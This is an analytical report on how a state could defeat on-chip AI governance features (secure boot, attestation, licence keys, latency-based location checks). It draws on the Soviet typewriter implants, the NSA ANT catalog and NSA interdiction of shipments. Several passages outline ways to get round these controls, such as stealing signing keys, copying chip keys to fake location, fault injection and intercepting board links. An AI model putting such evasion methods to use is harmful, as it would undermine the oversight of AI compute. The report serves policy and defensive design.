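# State capabilities for hardware implants, chip reverse engineering and supply-chain interdiction, and what they mean for on-chip AI governance

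## On-chip governance features and the ways a state could defeat them

An on-chip governance feature is a function in an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that reports or limits how or where someone uses the chip. Most proposals have one of two purposes. The first is to make it harder to smuggle the most advanced US AI chips into China, which smugglers do despite US sales restrictions, by having the chips report their location. The second is to let governments check what each other's chips are doing, which they would want if they some day agreed to limit or disclose large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models.

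Some of the chips will be in a country whose government, the host state, has physical access to them and may want their governance features to fail. How much an agreement can rely on those features depends on what a host state's engineers could do to them. There is no well-documented public case of a state trying to defeat such features, but there are public records of related activities. Intelligence services have altered equipment on its way to the buyer, agencies have stolen keys from suppliers, and laboratories have taken chips apart layer by layer.

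### What the features do, and which of them exist

Nearly all the proposed features depend on a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks the first software it runs. The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key and checks the signature whenever it powers up. This check, called secure boot, lets the chip start only with software that an approved party has signed. If secure boot fails, the other features fail too, because the host state can then load its own firmware that skips a licence check or reports false figures. Reading the public key out of the chip doesn't help an attacker, because that key can check signatures but not make them. The attacker has to find a flaw in the check, disrupt it, replace the public key on the chip, or steal the manufacturer's private key.

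A chip can also sign its own statements, but the private key must then be stored inside the chip, within the host state's reach. In remote attestation, the chip measures the firmware it has loaded, signs the measurement and sends it to an outside verifier. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes extending this to signed reports of the chip's workload, such as how much computation or which dataset a training run used. The reports would come from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds reports of which chips connect to which, with encrypted links that could cap the size of a cluster.

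With expiring licences, a security module on the chip would block operation unless it held a current licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew at intervals. A state that broke its agreement would get no renewal, and its chips would stop working when their current licences expired.

Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contain many of the parts needed for on-chip governance, according to CNAS. An iPhone uses such parts to block unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has counters that track operations, memory accesses and power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 proposed mechanisms from deployable to speculative. It rates these counters as the cheapest way to meter a chip's work but also the weakest against an adversary,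 because firmware can access them and Nvidia built them for debugging.

The sturdier designs still exist only as proposals. In one, a separate processor inside a protective enclosure monitors everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. In another, thousands of small off-switches are spread through the chip's circuits. Ansari cites a finding that on-chip mechanisms have no functional prototypes, which suggests that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari also cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough of the world's chips carry them.

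A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-proof one should make the hardware stop working if someone opens it. CNAS treats tamper-evidence as the nearer-term step and as good enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari argues that it is the right standard for treaties in general, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check states' nuclear declarations. That seems reasonable if the host state admits inspectors, since otherwise nobody will see the evidence of tampering.

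### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location reporting is the feature nearest to wide use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, which relies on "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the server times the reply. No signal outruns light, so if the round trip takes a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server obeys

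$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 km away, and usually a good deal nearer, because signals in optical fibre are slower and networks take detours. The chip's holder can delay the reply and make the chip look more distant, but cannot make it look closer.

However, the method locates the private key rather than the chip itself. Someone who copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen could load it into an ordinary computer in Malaysia, and that computer would respond on time. A location check is therefore about as reliable as the chip's protection of its key.

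Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence, its product in this area, as an opt-in service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Before its release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it would estimate location from the communication delay to Nvidia-run servers. The documented product looks more modest, and Nvidia's technical account describes no timing check. In that account, the data-centre operator installs an open-source program that reads status data from the machines and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also sign a measurement of their configuration, which Nvidia compares with the expected values daily or on demand. Chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, get the monitoring without this attestation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence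 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), which dates general availability to May 2026, also points out that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during an audit.

For most of 2026, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional for operators, and it cannot switch a chip off (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported one exception, for cloud companies in that region that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that rent out AI computing, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. It gave no starting date. Nvidia says the software now covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. O'Gara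 and colleagues give a similar number, more than 100,000 H100s, as an example of what a single leading developer trains with.

This should hinder a smuggler who has to pass an audit. But a host state that controls the data centre can uninstall the program, and the United States then knows only that the reports have stopped.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make some check of this kind a condition of export, though the bill has been loosened since it was introduced. The original Senate text of May 2025, on the U.S. Congress website, required location verification on covered chips within 180 days of enactment. Another draft, on the House Rules Committee website, lists on-site audits and company certifications alongside location signals. By March 2026 the deadline had been extended to one year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) counts roughly four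 kinds of mechanism that the committee text permits, and says that any one would suffice and the Commerce Department would choose. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed this version 42–0, and that it does not require location tracking or remote shut-off.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. This account rests on Foster's recollection alone, because Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed it.

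In November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people as saying that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include the act in the final package. Congress had not yet released or voted on that package. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Depending on the final wording, an exporter might be able to comply through audits alone, with no new function in the chip.

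### The host state as an attacker

Most commercial chip security assumes an attacker who has less money and time than a government and more need for secrecy. A thief who destroys a stolen phone while trying to break into it has no second one to try. A host state may hold tens of thousands of chips, and if its engineers ruin 300 out of 100,000 while developing a method, they lose 0.3% of the stock. They can also work openly in a funded state laboratory without risking arrest. CNAS accepts that commercial versions of these features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level tampering among the open problems.

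The host state still lacks the manufacturer's signing keys and design files unless it steals them, and the manufacturer can fix a flaw in the next generation of chips. The state may also have to hide that it has defeated the controls. CNAS distinguishes covertly adversarial settings from openly adversarial ones. A state that has left an agreement only needs to keep its chips running, but one that claims to comply must keep sending plausible signed reports on time while the chips do something else.

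The difficulty of an attack also depends heavily on how the manufacturer assigned keys. If a whole product line uses the same key (a shared secret), an attacker who extracts it from one chip has it for all of them, whereas if each chip has a unique key (a per-chip secret), the attacker has to start again with the next chip.

### Routes of attack

Interdiction means diverting equipment during shipment, altering it and sending it on to the buyer. The alteration may be a hardware implant, which is an added or modified physical component that gives an outsider access to a device or control over it.

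An attacker can also target the companies that design and make the chip. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. It would be very hard to find afterwards, but inserting one requires an insider or control over the process. Theft is less demanding. A copy of the design files saves months of laboratory work, and a stolen signing key lets the thief produce firmware that secure boot will accept.

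An attacker who has the chip can reverse engineer it, recovering its structure and function from the finished product. The usual goal is the netlist, a list of the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. With a netlist, engineers can search for a flaw in the licence check or find where the chip stores its keys. An attacker can also infer a secret without a netlist by using a side-channel attack, which measures the chip's power use, emissions or timing while it works normally.

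The remaining route is to change the chip or its behaviour. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for example with voltage or light, so that it skips or corrupts a check. A focused ion beam (FIB) is a laboratory instrument that can permanently alter a chip by cutting and adding connections. Researchers have published successful attacks of both kinds on commercial security chips.

### Two directions of attack

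Most of what the public knows about state attacks on hardware comes from espionage, in which one state tampers with equipment that another will use. The spy gets brief access, often to a single machine, and must leave behind something small that can work unattended and unnoticed for years. The operation can be worthwhile even if it succeeds only once, provided it reaches the right target.

Implants target other people's hardware, but a state trying to defeat a governance feature would mostly be attacking chips it already holds. It doesn't need to intercept shipments, and it doesn't need to hide the tampering if no inspector is coming. It does need to unlock chips in large numbers, because a training run uses tens of thousands and freeing one from its licence achieves almost nothing. An implant found in a router is therefore weak evidence that a state could unlock a data centre full of AI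 chips, though it does show that the state employs people who understand other companies' hardware well enough to alter it. Evidence of key theft is far more relevant, because a stolen signing key works just as well on chips the state owns.

Given the espionage record, a host state may also suspect that a governance feature is itself an implant. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location functions could serve as backdoors into secure systems, and that Nvidia firmly denied it. A government with that worry has a defensive reason to take the chips apart, and in doing so it would also learn how to disable the feature.

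### Grades of evidence

Public evidence on all this comes in four grades, and they support different kinds of conclusion.

- A leaked document records what an agency told its own staff. It is good evidence that a tool or programme existed, and poorer evidence of how well it worked, since people oversell their projects internally as they do elsewhere.
- An official account, such as an indictment, a declassified history or testimony to a legislature, has a named body answerable for it. That body also chose what to leave out.
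- A published experiment gives the equipment, the target and often the time taken, and other laboratories can repeat it. The target tends to be older and simpler than a current AI chip.
- A disputed press report rests on sources whom readers cannot check, against denials from the companies or governments concerned. It may be true, but no estimate of cost or capability should depend on it.

The detailed material on state operations comes largely from leaks between 2010 and 2015, above all the files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave to journalists in 2013. It mostly covers American and British agencies because their documents leaked. No leak of similar depth covers Chinese or Russian hardware work, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to either country's skill, and China is the host state in most current proposals. The files also predate the H100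 by most of a decade and describe methods for the routers, phones and servers of their time. Published experiments are more recent, but small university teams did many of them on modest budgets, and a state laboratory can presumably do at least as much.

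## Hardware implants in leaked catalogs and recovered devices

A recovered implant is better evidence than a leaked description, because whoever finds it can take it apart and learn what it did. The find with the fullest public account dates from 1984, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, discovered Soviet implants in electric typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow. The agency named the operation Project GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA itself, draws on internal reports and interviews with people who took part.

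### Project GUNMAN

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. Maneki doesn't name the country, but the Crypto Museum identifies it as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that making its components took a large modern industry, so the Soviets had probably made more than one. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan to replace all the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines in the United States. The Americans brought in about ten tons of equipment and took out eleven, moving much of it by hand because the Soviets had turned off the embassy's lift.

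About 25 people then searched for bugs. They inspected each item by eye, x-rayed it and compared the image with a known standard. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He x-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length and looked solid to the naked eye. Even with the x-rays, engineers argued the next morning over whether they had a bug or a typewriter with built-in memory. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained implants. Inspectors later found seven more in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate, which made 16 in all.

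A Selectric prints with a ball embossed with characters. When the typist presses a key, metal arms tilt and turn the ball until the right character faces the paper, and each character has its own pattern of arm movements. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic ones with a strong magnet in each tip. Sensors in the bar picked up the magnets' movements, and the implant's electronics reduced each keystroke to a four-bit code. After storing eight codes, the implant sent them by radio in one short burst to a nearby listening post.

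The implant's four-bit code allowed only 16 values, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so some characters must have shared a code. The implant also missed spaces, tabs, backspaces and hyphens, because none of them moved the ball. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had likely recovered the text despite these gaps.

The first of the altered typewriters went to Moscow in October 1976, so the operation ran undetected for nearly eight years. Its designers evidently knew how American inspectors worked. They put the transmissions in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, filtered out the harmonics that one type of American detector was designed to pick up, and built the implants so they could be switched off remotely when an inspection team was nearby. Much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s and couldn't detect such short transmissions.

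The Americans also missed some clues. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters that year, but he x-rayed only the motor and the parts that powered it. Based on Maneki's delivery dates, three of the four implants then in the embassy ran on batteries and did not alter those parts.

Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. This most likely happened while Soviet customs held the typewriters on their way to the embassy. Designing the implant must have taken far longer, since the NSA found five versions. Maneki gives no figure for Soviet staff or spending, and none seems to be public. The damage is unclear because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and the FBI could not establish who had used the machines.

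The NSA chose to reverse engineer the implant in-house rather than hire a contractor. Maneki's description of the magnetic sensor and remote control cites an interim report dated 6 September 1984, so the team seems to have understood the basic design within about six weeks. That is encouraging for anyone trying to understand another country's hardware, though the implant was far simpler than a modern processor.

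### The NSA's ANT catalog

The NSA's own implants became public in December 2013, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages of a classified catalog. An NSA division known as ANT had written them in 2008 and 2009 to offer its products to Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit. Neither Der Spiegel nor Jacob Appelbaum, who co-wrote its article, has said that the pages came from Edward Snowden, though many people assumed they did. James Bamford, who writes about the NSA and had unrestricted access to Snowden's files, searched them and found no reference to the catalog. The security expert Bruce Schneier also thinks that someone other than Snowden leaked it.

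This uncertainty matters less because other evidence suggests that the catalog is genuine. A group called the Shadow Brokers later released hacking software whose code names matched names in the catalog. Der Spiegel's *NSA's Secret Toolbox* (2014) reports that the NSA declined to discuss specific allegations and called TAO "a unique national asset". It also cautions that the published pages are out of date and very probably incomplete.

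*Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) gives a price range from free to $250,000. The top price is for NEBULA, a portable mobile-phone base station that isn't an implant. By a rough count, only about a third of the products involve hardware that goes inside or beside the target's equipment. The others are mostly software, altered firmware, and stand-alone devices for tracking phones.

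NSA (2014), a scanned copy of the catalog pages, has a sheet for each product, usually with a date, price and status. The price of COTTONMOUTH-II is clearer in Schneier's transcription, *COTTONMOUTH-II*. For products priced by the batch, the unit price here is the batch price divided by the number of units.

| Item | What it is | Listed price | Price per unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Implant in a USB plug | $1,015,000 for 50 | $20,300 | Due January 2009 |
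| COTTONMOUTH-II | Implant in a USB socket | $200,000 for 50 | $4,000 | Due September 2008; needed further integration |
| COTTONMOUTH-III | Implant in a combined network and USB socket | $1,248,000 for 50 | $24,960 | Due May 2009 |
| FIREWALK | Implant in a combined network and USB socket | $537,000 for 50 | $10,740 | Prototype, August 2008 |
| RAGEMASTER | Implant in a monitor cable | $30 | $30 | Operational; made as needed |
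| TRINITY | Miniature computer for use in implants | $625,000 for 100 | $6,250 | Special order |
| HOWLERMONKEY | Radio for use in implants | $1,000 each for 25 | $1,000 | Available; three months' delivery |

COTTONMOUTH-I looks like an ordinary USB plug, and one version came permanently attached to a keyboard. It contains a small computer, a USB hub and a radio. Once somebody plugs it in, operators nearby can load software onto the target computer and get data out by radio, even if that computer has no network connection. Several of the devices can also pass messages to each other. COTTONMOUTH-II has no long-range radio and relies on a separate relay hidden elsewhere in the computer's case.

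FIREWALK sits in the socket where the network cable enters the machine, so all the traffic on that cable passes through it. It can copy the traffic, send selected parts out over its own radio link, and inject new data into the network on command. Operators could use it to open a private connection into a network whose firewall would otherwise block them.

RAGEMASTER is much simpler, since it has no transmitter. A technician hides it in the thick bead on a monitor cable, where it taps the wire that carries the red part of the picture. An operator then points a radar at it from nearby. The implant reflects the beam with the video signal imprinted on it, and the operator's computer uses the reflection to reconstruct what the monitor is showing. The $30 price covers only the implant. PHOTOANGLO, a radar that the NSA was developing with its British counterpart GCHQ for this kind of work, was planned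 to cost $40,000.

GODSURGE is the item most relevant to controlling a processor. It is software that runs on a hardware implant called FLUXBABBITT, which a technician attaches to the debugging port of certain Dell servers. Together they cost $500, including installation. Engineers use a debugging port to control the processor directly during development, and manufacturers commonly leave the connection on the boards they sell, as the security company LevelBlue explains. On these Dell servers, the connector's pins were missing but the contacts were still there. The implant could use those contacts to reinstall the NSA's software each time the server started.

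### Reading the prices

These prices are a poor guide to what the implants cost to develop. The catalog lists much of its software at $0, which can't include the salaries of the people who wrote it, and the hardware prices probably leave out design work too. Some prices are also hard to explain as production costs. COTTONMOUTH-II contains the same digital hardware as COTTONMOUTH-I, which is built around a TRINITY module, yet COTTONMOUTH-II's unit price of $4,000 is less than the $6,250 for TRINITY alone. The $4,000 may cover only part of the device, or it may be a mistake.

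ANT designed some of its implants around shared modules. COTTONMOUTH-I and COTTONMOUTH-III both use TRINITY, which packs a processor, memory and a reprogrammable logic chip into a package smaller than a penny, and the HOWLERMONKEY radio, one version of which measures 16 mm on each side. ANT could therefore fit a new connector around existing parts instead of designing each implant from scratch. A successor to TRINITY in an even smaller package was due in June 2010.

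Most of the parts were probably ordinary. Two of the $30 radar devices (a room microphone and a location beacon) use only commercial components so that nobody who finds one can trace it to the NSA. After the leak, security researchers started the NSA Playset, a project that builds open versions of the catalog's devices. They have made a USB implant, radar reflectors and an equivalent of GODSURGE and its hardware. The published designs show that the functions in the catalog are feasible and that small groups can reproduce several of them without a state laboratory, though the copies may not match the originals in size, range or reliability.

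The NSA used at least some of this hardware, but it is also uncertain how widely. The sheets for COTTONMOUTH and FIREWALK date from August 2008, when the products were months from delivery or still prototypes, and nobody appears to have publicly produced a recovered example of either. The sheet for GINSU, which works with a hardware implant in a desktop computer's expansion slot, lists it as released and deployed, and RAGEMASTER was operational. Der Spiegel adds that the NSA evidently used hardware implants from the catalog to tap encrypted fax machines.

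### Hardware implants and firmware implants

Many of the products in the catalog add no physical part, though press accounts often call them all implants. A firmware implant changes only the code stored in a chip that was already there. It can survive reinstalling the operating system, and often wiping the hard disk, because it sits below the operating system and the files on the disk. An x-ray won't reveal it, since the machine contains no new parts.

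ANT's firmware products included DEITYBOUNCE, which altered the start-up code of Dell servers, and IRATEMONK, which altered the code inside hard drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung. JETPLOW altered the firmware of Cisco firewalls and, according to its status line, had been "widely deployed" by the NSA. Operators could install it over the internet if another NSA program was already on the firewall. Firmware that can be installed remotely has a large advantage over hardware for a spy, because each extra copy costs almost nothing and nobody has to touch the device.

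Some products combined hardware and software. IRONCHEF, whose catalog sheet appears in Schneier (2014), altered the start-up code of a Hewlett-Packard server so that it could communicate with a hardware implant called WAGONBED. The implant had a two-way radio and connected to a simple data link that chips on a motherboard use to exchange information. If the server's owner removed the NSA's spying software, operators at a listening post could use IRONCHEF to find out why and reinstall it.

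The distinction between altered firmware and added hardware matters for AI chips because secure boot protects only against altered firmware. Much of the equipment in the catalog dates from a time when secure boot was uncommon, so ANT's success with firmware in 2008 is little evidence of whether it could alter an H100's firmware. Secure boot also does not stop someone from attaching a device to the circuit board. Whether that device can do anything useful depends on which connections the chip exposes and whether it accepts what arrives through them without verification.

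### The manufacturers' denials

Several of the companies in the catalog denied having helped. Cisco told Der Spiegel that it "does not work with any government to modify our equipment". Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications, and Dell said it complied with the law in every country where it operates. Hewlett-Packard said of the report that it did "not believe any of it to be true".

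Most of these statements are compatible with the catalog being genuine. Vermont Public's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* (2013) also noted that Der Spiegel found no sign in the documents that the companies were complicit. The agency could have bought the products like any other customer and studied them until it found a place for an implant. That would be more worrying for on-chip governance than complicity, since it would mean that engineers understood commercial equipment well enough to alter it without the manufacturer's help. But the catalog doesn't record how ANT got its technical information. The agency may instead have stolen design documents, or had help from individual employees without their companies' knowledge.

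### Vault 7, i-Soon and Knownsec

Later leaks contain much less hardware. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began to publish Vault 7, a large collection of CIA hacking documents. It is almost certainly authentic, because a US jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of leaking it. Nearly all of its tools are software. The closest to a hardware implant is Sonic Screwdriver, an ordinary Apple network adapter with altered firmware that lets an attacker start a Mac from their own drive. Someone has to plug the adapter in by hand. Because the CIA added no components to it, it is a firmware implant. Another tool, NightSkies, is software that an officer loads onto a new iPhone before the target receives it.

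Two leaks from Chinese contractors offer a rare view of Chinese capabilities. In February 2024 somebody posted internal documents from i-Soon, a company that sells hacking services to Chinese police and security agencies. The documents include product brochures, and one product is a device that looks like a portable phone charger and attacks phones and networks over Wi-Fi. An operative carries it close to the target but doesn't install it in anyone else's equipment, so it isn't a hardware implant like COTTONMOUTH or the GUNMAN bar.

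In November 2025, press coverage of a leak from Knownsec, another Chinese security company, described a similar product, a portable charger that copies data from a phone while appearing to charge it. The evidence is weaker than for i-Soon. Few outsiders have examined the Knownsec files, whereas for i-Soon there is also an official account from US prosecutors, who charged several of its employees in 2025.

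On paper, the Chinese devices look cruder than the NSA's equipment from more than a decade earlier. The comparison is uneven, though, because the ANT catalog came from a specialist division inside an intelligence agency, while i-Soon and Knownsec are commercial suppliers.

### Access from outside the processor

All these implants were placed where a technician could reach, such as in a typewriter's support bar, a plug, a cable, an expansion slot or a debugging port. None of the known ones changes the internal logic of a processor. Even Bloomberg's disputed 2018 report about server motherboards alleged an extra component on the board. Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) says the report names no sources.

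Intelligence agencies may have had no reason to alter processors. If a $500 attachment to a debugging port gives control of a server, an agency doesn't need to spend months changing the processor. That would also require either factory access or laboratory tools that work at the scale of the chip's wiring. The catalog is therefore weak evidence about whether the NSA could have altered a chip's logic in 2008, and no evidence about what a state could do now.

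The quantities are also small. The NSA found 16 typewriters that the Soviets had altered over nearly eight years, and ANT priced its more expensive implants in batches of 50 or 100. These quantities were enough for espionage against selected targets, but the catalogs don't show any agency producing or installing hardware implants on the scale of a large AI data centre.

The clearest lesson for designers of on-chip governance features is that the wiring around a chip can be attacked. FLUXBABBITT and WAGONBED both attached to connections that the server's manufacturer had left accessible. If a governance feature relies on a separate security chip elsewhere on the board, the host state's engineers could similarly try to place a device on the link between the two chips, where it might block messages or replay old ones. Encrypting and authenticating that link would make this much harder, as would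 putting the feature inside the AI chip and permanently disabling the debugging port before sale. With the second option, the host state would have to attack the chip's interior, and the techniques in these catalogs would be of little help.

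## Interception of equipment in transit

The Soviets most likely installed the implants in the Moscow embassy's typewriters while customs officers held the machines. The fullest public account of a similar operation is the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development unit. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) The article comes from the Snowden files. According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it with his 2014 book, and Der Spiegel printed a less redacted version in 2015.

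### The June 2010 article

The NSA intercepts a shipment of servers, routers or other network equipment on its way to a target and redirects it to a secret location. There, TAO staff install beacon implants with support from the agency's Remote Operations Center, which runs hacking operations over networks. A beacon contacts its operators once the machine is running and gives them a way in. The staff then repack the equipment and send it on to the original address. One photograph shows people carefully opening a package, and another shows the "load station" where staff install the beacon.

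The author doesn't specify whether a beacon is an added component or altered firmware, but it was probably firmware in at least some cases. *Tailored Access Operations 2007* (2019), an internal NSA presentation, describes a TAO division that builds firmware and software for operators to install over a network or "by physical interdiction".

The article's example is a shipment to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company. The NSA knew that the company wanted the devices for its internet backbone, the main lines that carry the country's traffic. After several months, one beacon called back. When TAO explored the network behind it, analysts unexpectedly found that Syria's mobile network used the same backbone. The NSA had never broken into the mobile network. It could now automatically collect records of who called whom and where they were, and it went on to get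 call records from other mobile networks in the region. It also gained access to a telephone switch, which let it listen to targets' calls.

The article gives no figures for how many shipments the NSA diverted, what an operation cost or how often one failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many beacons there were besides the Syrian one, or how many never called back. The article also doesn't explain how the agency got the packages from the carrier or how long it kept them. The author calls these operations some of TAO's most productive, but was describing their own unit's work to colleagues, so the claim deserves some skepticism. The missing figures don't imply poor results, since the NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation Classification Guide* can require a higher classification for details of targets, capabilities or "level of success" in this kind of work.

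The Intercept describes a second case, from a slide in a 2013 NSA review. The NSA was targeting a network for classified internet phone calls, whose owner had ordered equipment from a manufacturer in China. The agency intercepted the equipment at an "overseas location" and put beacons in it. According to the slide, the operation succeeded thanks to analysts who had worked out in detail how the target bought its hardware. This shows that the NSA could intercept goods outside the United States, including goods that no American company had made.

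Evidence about other countries is thinner. In a 2009 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that China was "probably" carrying out supply-chain operations and that Russia was able to. They called such operations "difficult and resource-intensive" and admitted they lacked the technology to detect them reliably. According to the leaked US files, France used an easier method in Senegal, supplying the equipment itself. Its foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything that passed through them. Israel also had no need to intercept equipment in its 2024 pager operation, because it controlled the supplier.

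### TAREX

The NSA also has staff whose job is to get physically close to equipment, through a programme called Target Exploitation (TAREX) that it funds and directs together with the US Army's intelligence command. According to the NSA's *Target Exploitation Classification Guide* (2012), TAREX performs "physical subversion", which includes work on supply chains and hardware implants. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) adds that TAREX staff take part in operations by the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. In another NSA document that The Intercept cites, "supply-chain operations" means interdiction.

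The guide places TAREX staff in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, at NSA centres in Hawaii, Texas and Georgia, and under cover in US embassies. The Intercept points out that China, South Korea and Germany all have large makers of telecommunications equipment. This suggests a link to those manufacturers, but the guide doesn't describe what the staff do in these countries, and the German post could exist because the NSA's European headquarters is on the same site. The guide is good evidence that the NSA had people assigned to interdiction in 2012, but it doesn't include how many there were or what they achieved. In a 2010 book, a former US intelligence officer described TAREX teams in Afghanistan as usually two or three people, though they were gathering intelligence in a war zone rather than altering shipments.

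### Cisco's protest and its decoy addresses

The newsletter's photographs appear to show technicians working on equipment from Cisco, the largest American maker of routers. On 15 May 2014 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama, "We simply cannot operate this way," and asked for new standards of conduct for the agency (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (Hesseldahl, 2014) notes that nobody had independently verified the photographs or accused Cisco of cooperating. Within a week Chambers was calling for an agreement "among countries" not to interfere with the supply chain (Network Computing, 2014, *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes*).

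By March 2015 Cisco was also trying to hide deliveries to its most worried customers by shipping to addresses unconnected to them. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) quotes its security chief, John Stewart, on the practice. An agency that didn't know which box was going to its target would "have to target all of them", he said. Some customers drove to a distributor to collect their equipment. In CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses*, Stewart concedes that Cisco loses control of a package once DHL or FedEx has it. Cisco had also looked for spy chips in its routers and found none, but Stewart acknowledged that the company didn't know what one would look like.

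A decoy address helps against an agency that picks out packages by the name on the label, but much less against one that learns of the order in another way, such as by reading the customer's email or Cisco's sales records. The goods also have to get from the decoy address to the customer. A reader of Schneier (2015), *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, pointed out that a ton of network equipment arriving at an ordinary address would itself attract attention. Decoys probably made some operations more expensive for the NSA. They would hardly work for an AI data centre, because a delivery of thousands of servers to a decoy address would be conspicuous.

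### Trackers in AI-chip shipments

US authorities have used a milder form of the technique on AI hardware to enforce export controls. In August 2025 Reuters reported that they had hidden location trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. The report, reprinted as The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others in the server trade. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

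All the sources are anonymous, and The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* notes that the government has not officially confirmed the practice. The companies' replies don't contradict the report. Dell said it was not aware of such a programme and Nvidia said it doesn't install secret trackers, while Super Micro declined to comment and AMD didn't answer. US agencies have also put trackers in shipments of other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, for decades. The report is therefore quite believable, but it doesn't show that the authorities can alter AI chips, because adding a tracker to a shipment doesn't change the chip. Reuters' sources in the trade also didn't know who had installed the trackers or where on the route, so the authorities may not have diverted the shipments.

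Trackers are also fairly easy to defeat. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Super Micro servers.

The enforcement cases that became public in late 2026 relied on customs inspections and paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 30 servers declared as ordinary electronics in October, after finding 72 in June. At the end of November, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server rack found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that the rack came to light after a Shanghai firm pledged it as security for a bank loan and its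 serial numbers appeared in Chinese regulatory filings, about a year after it had reached the Malaysian customer.

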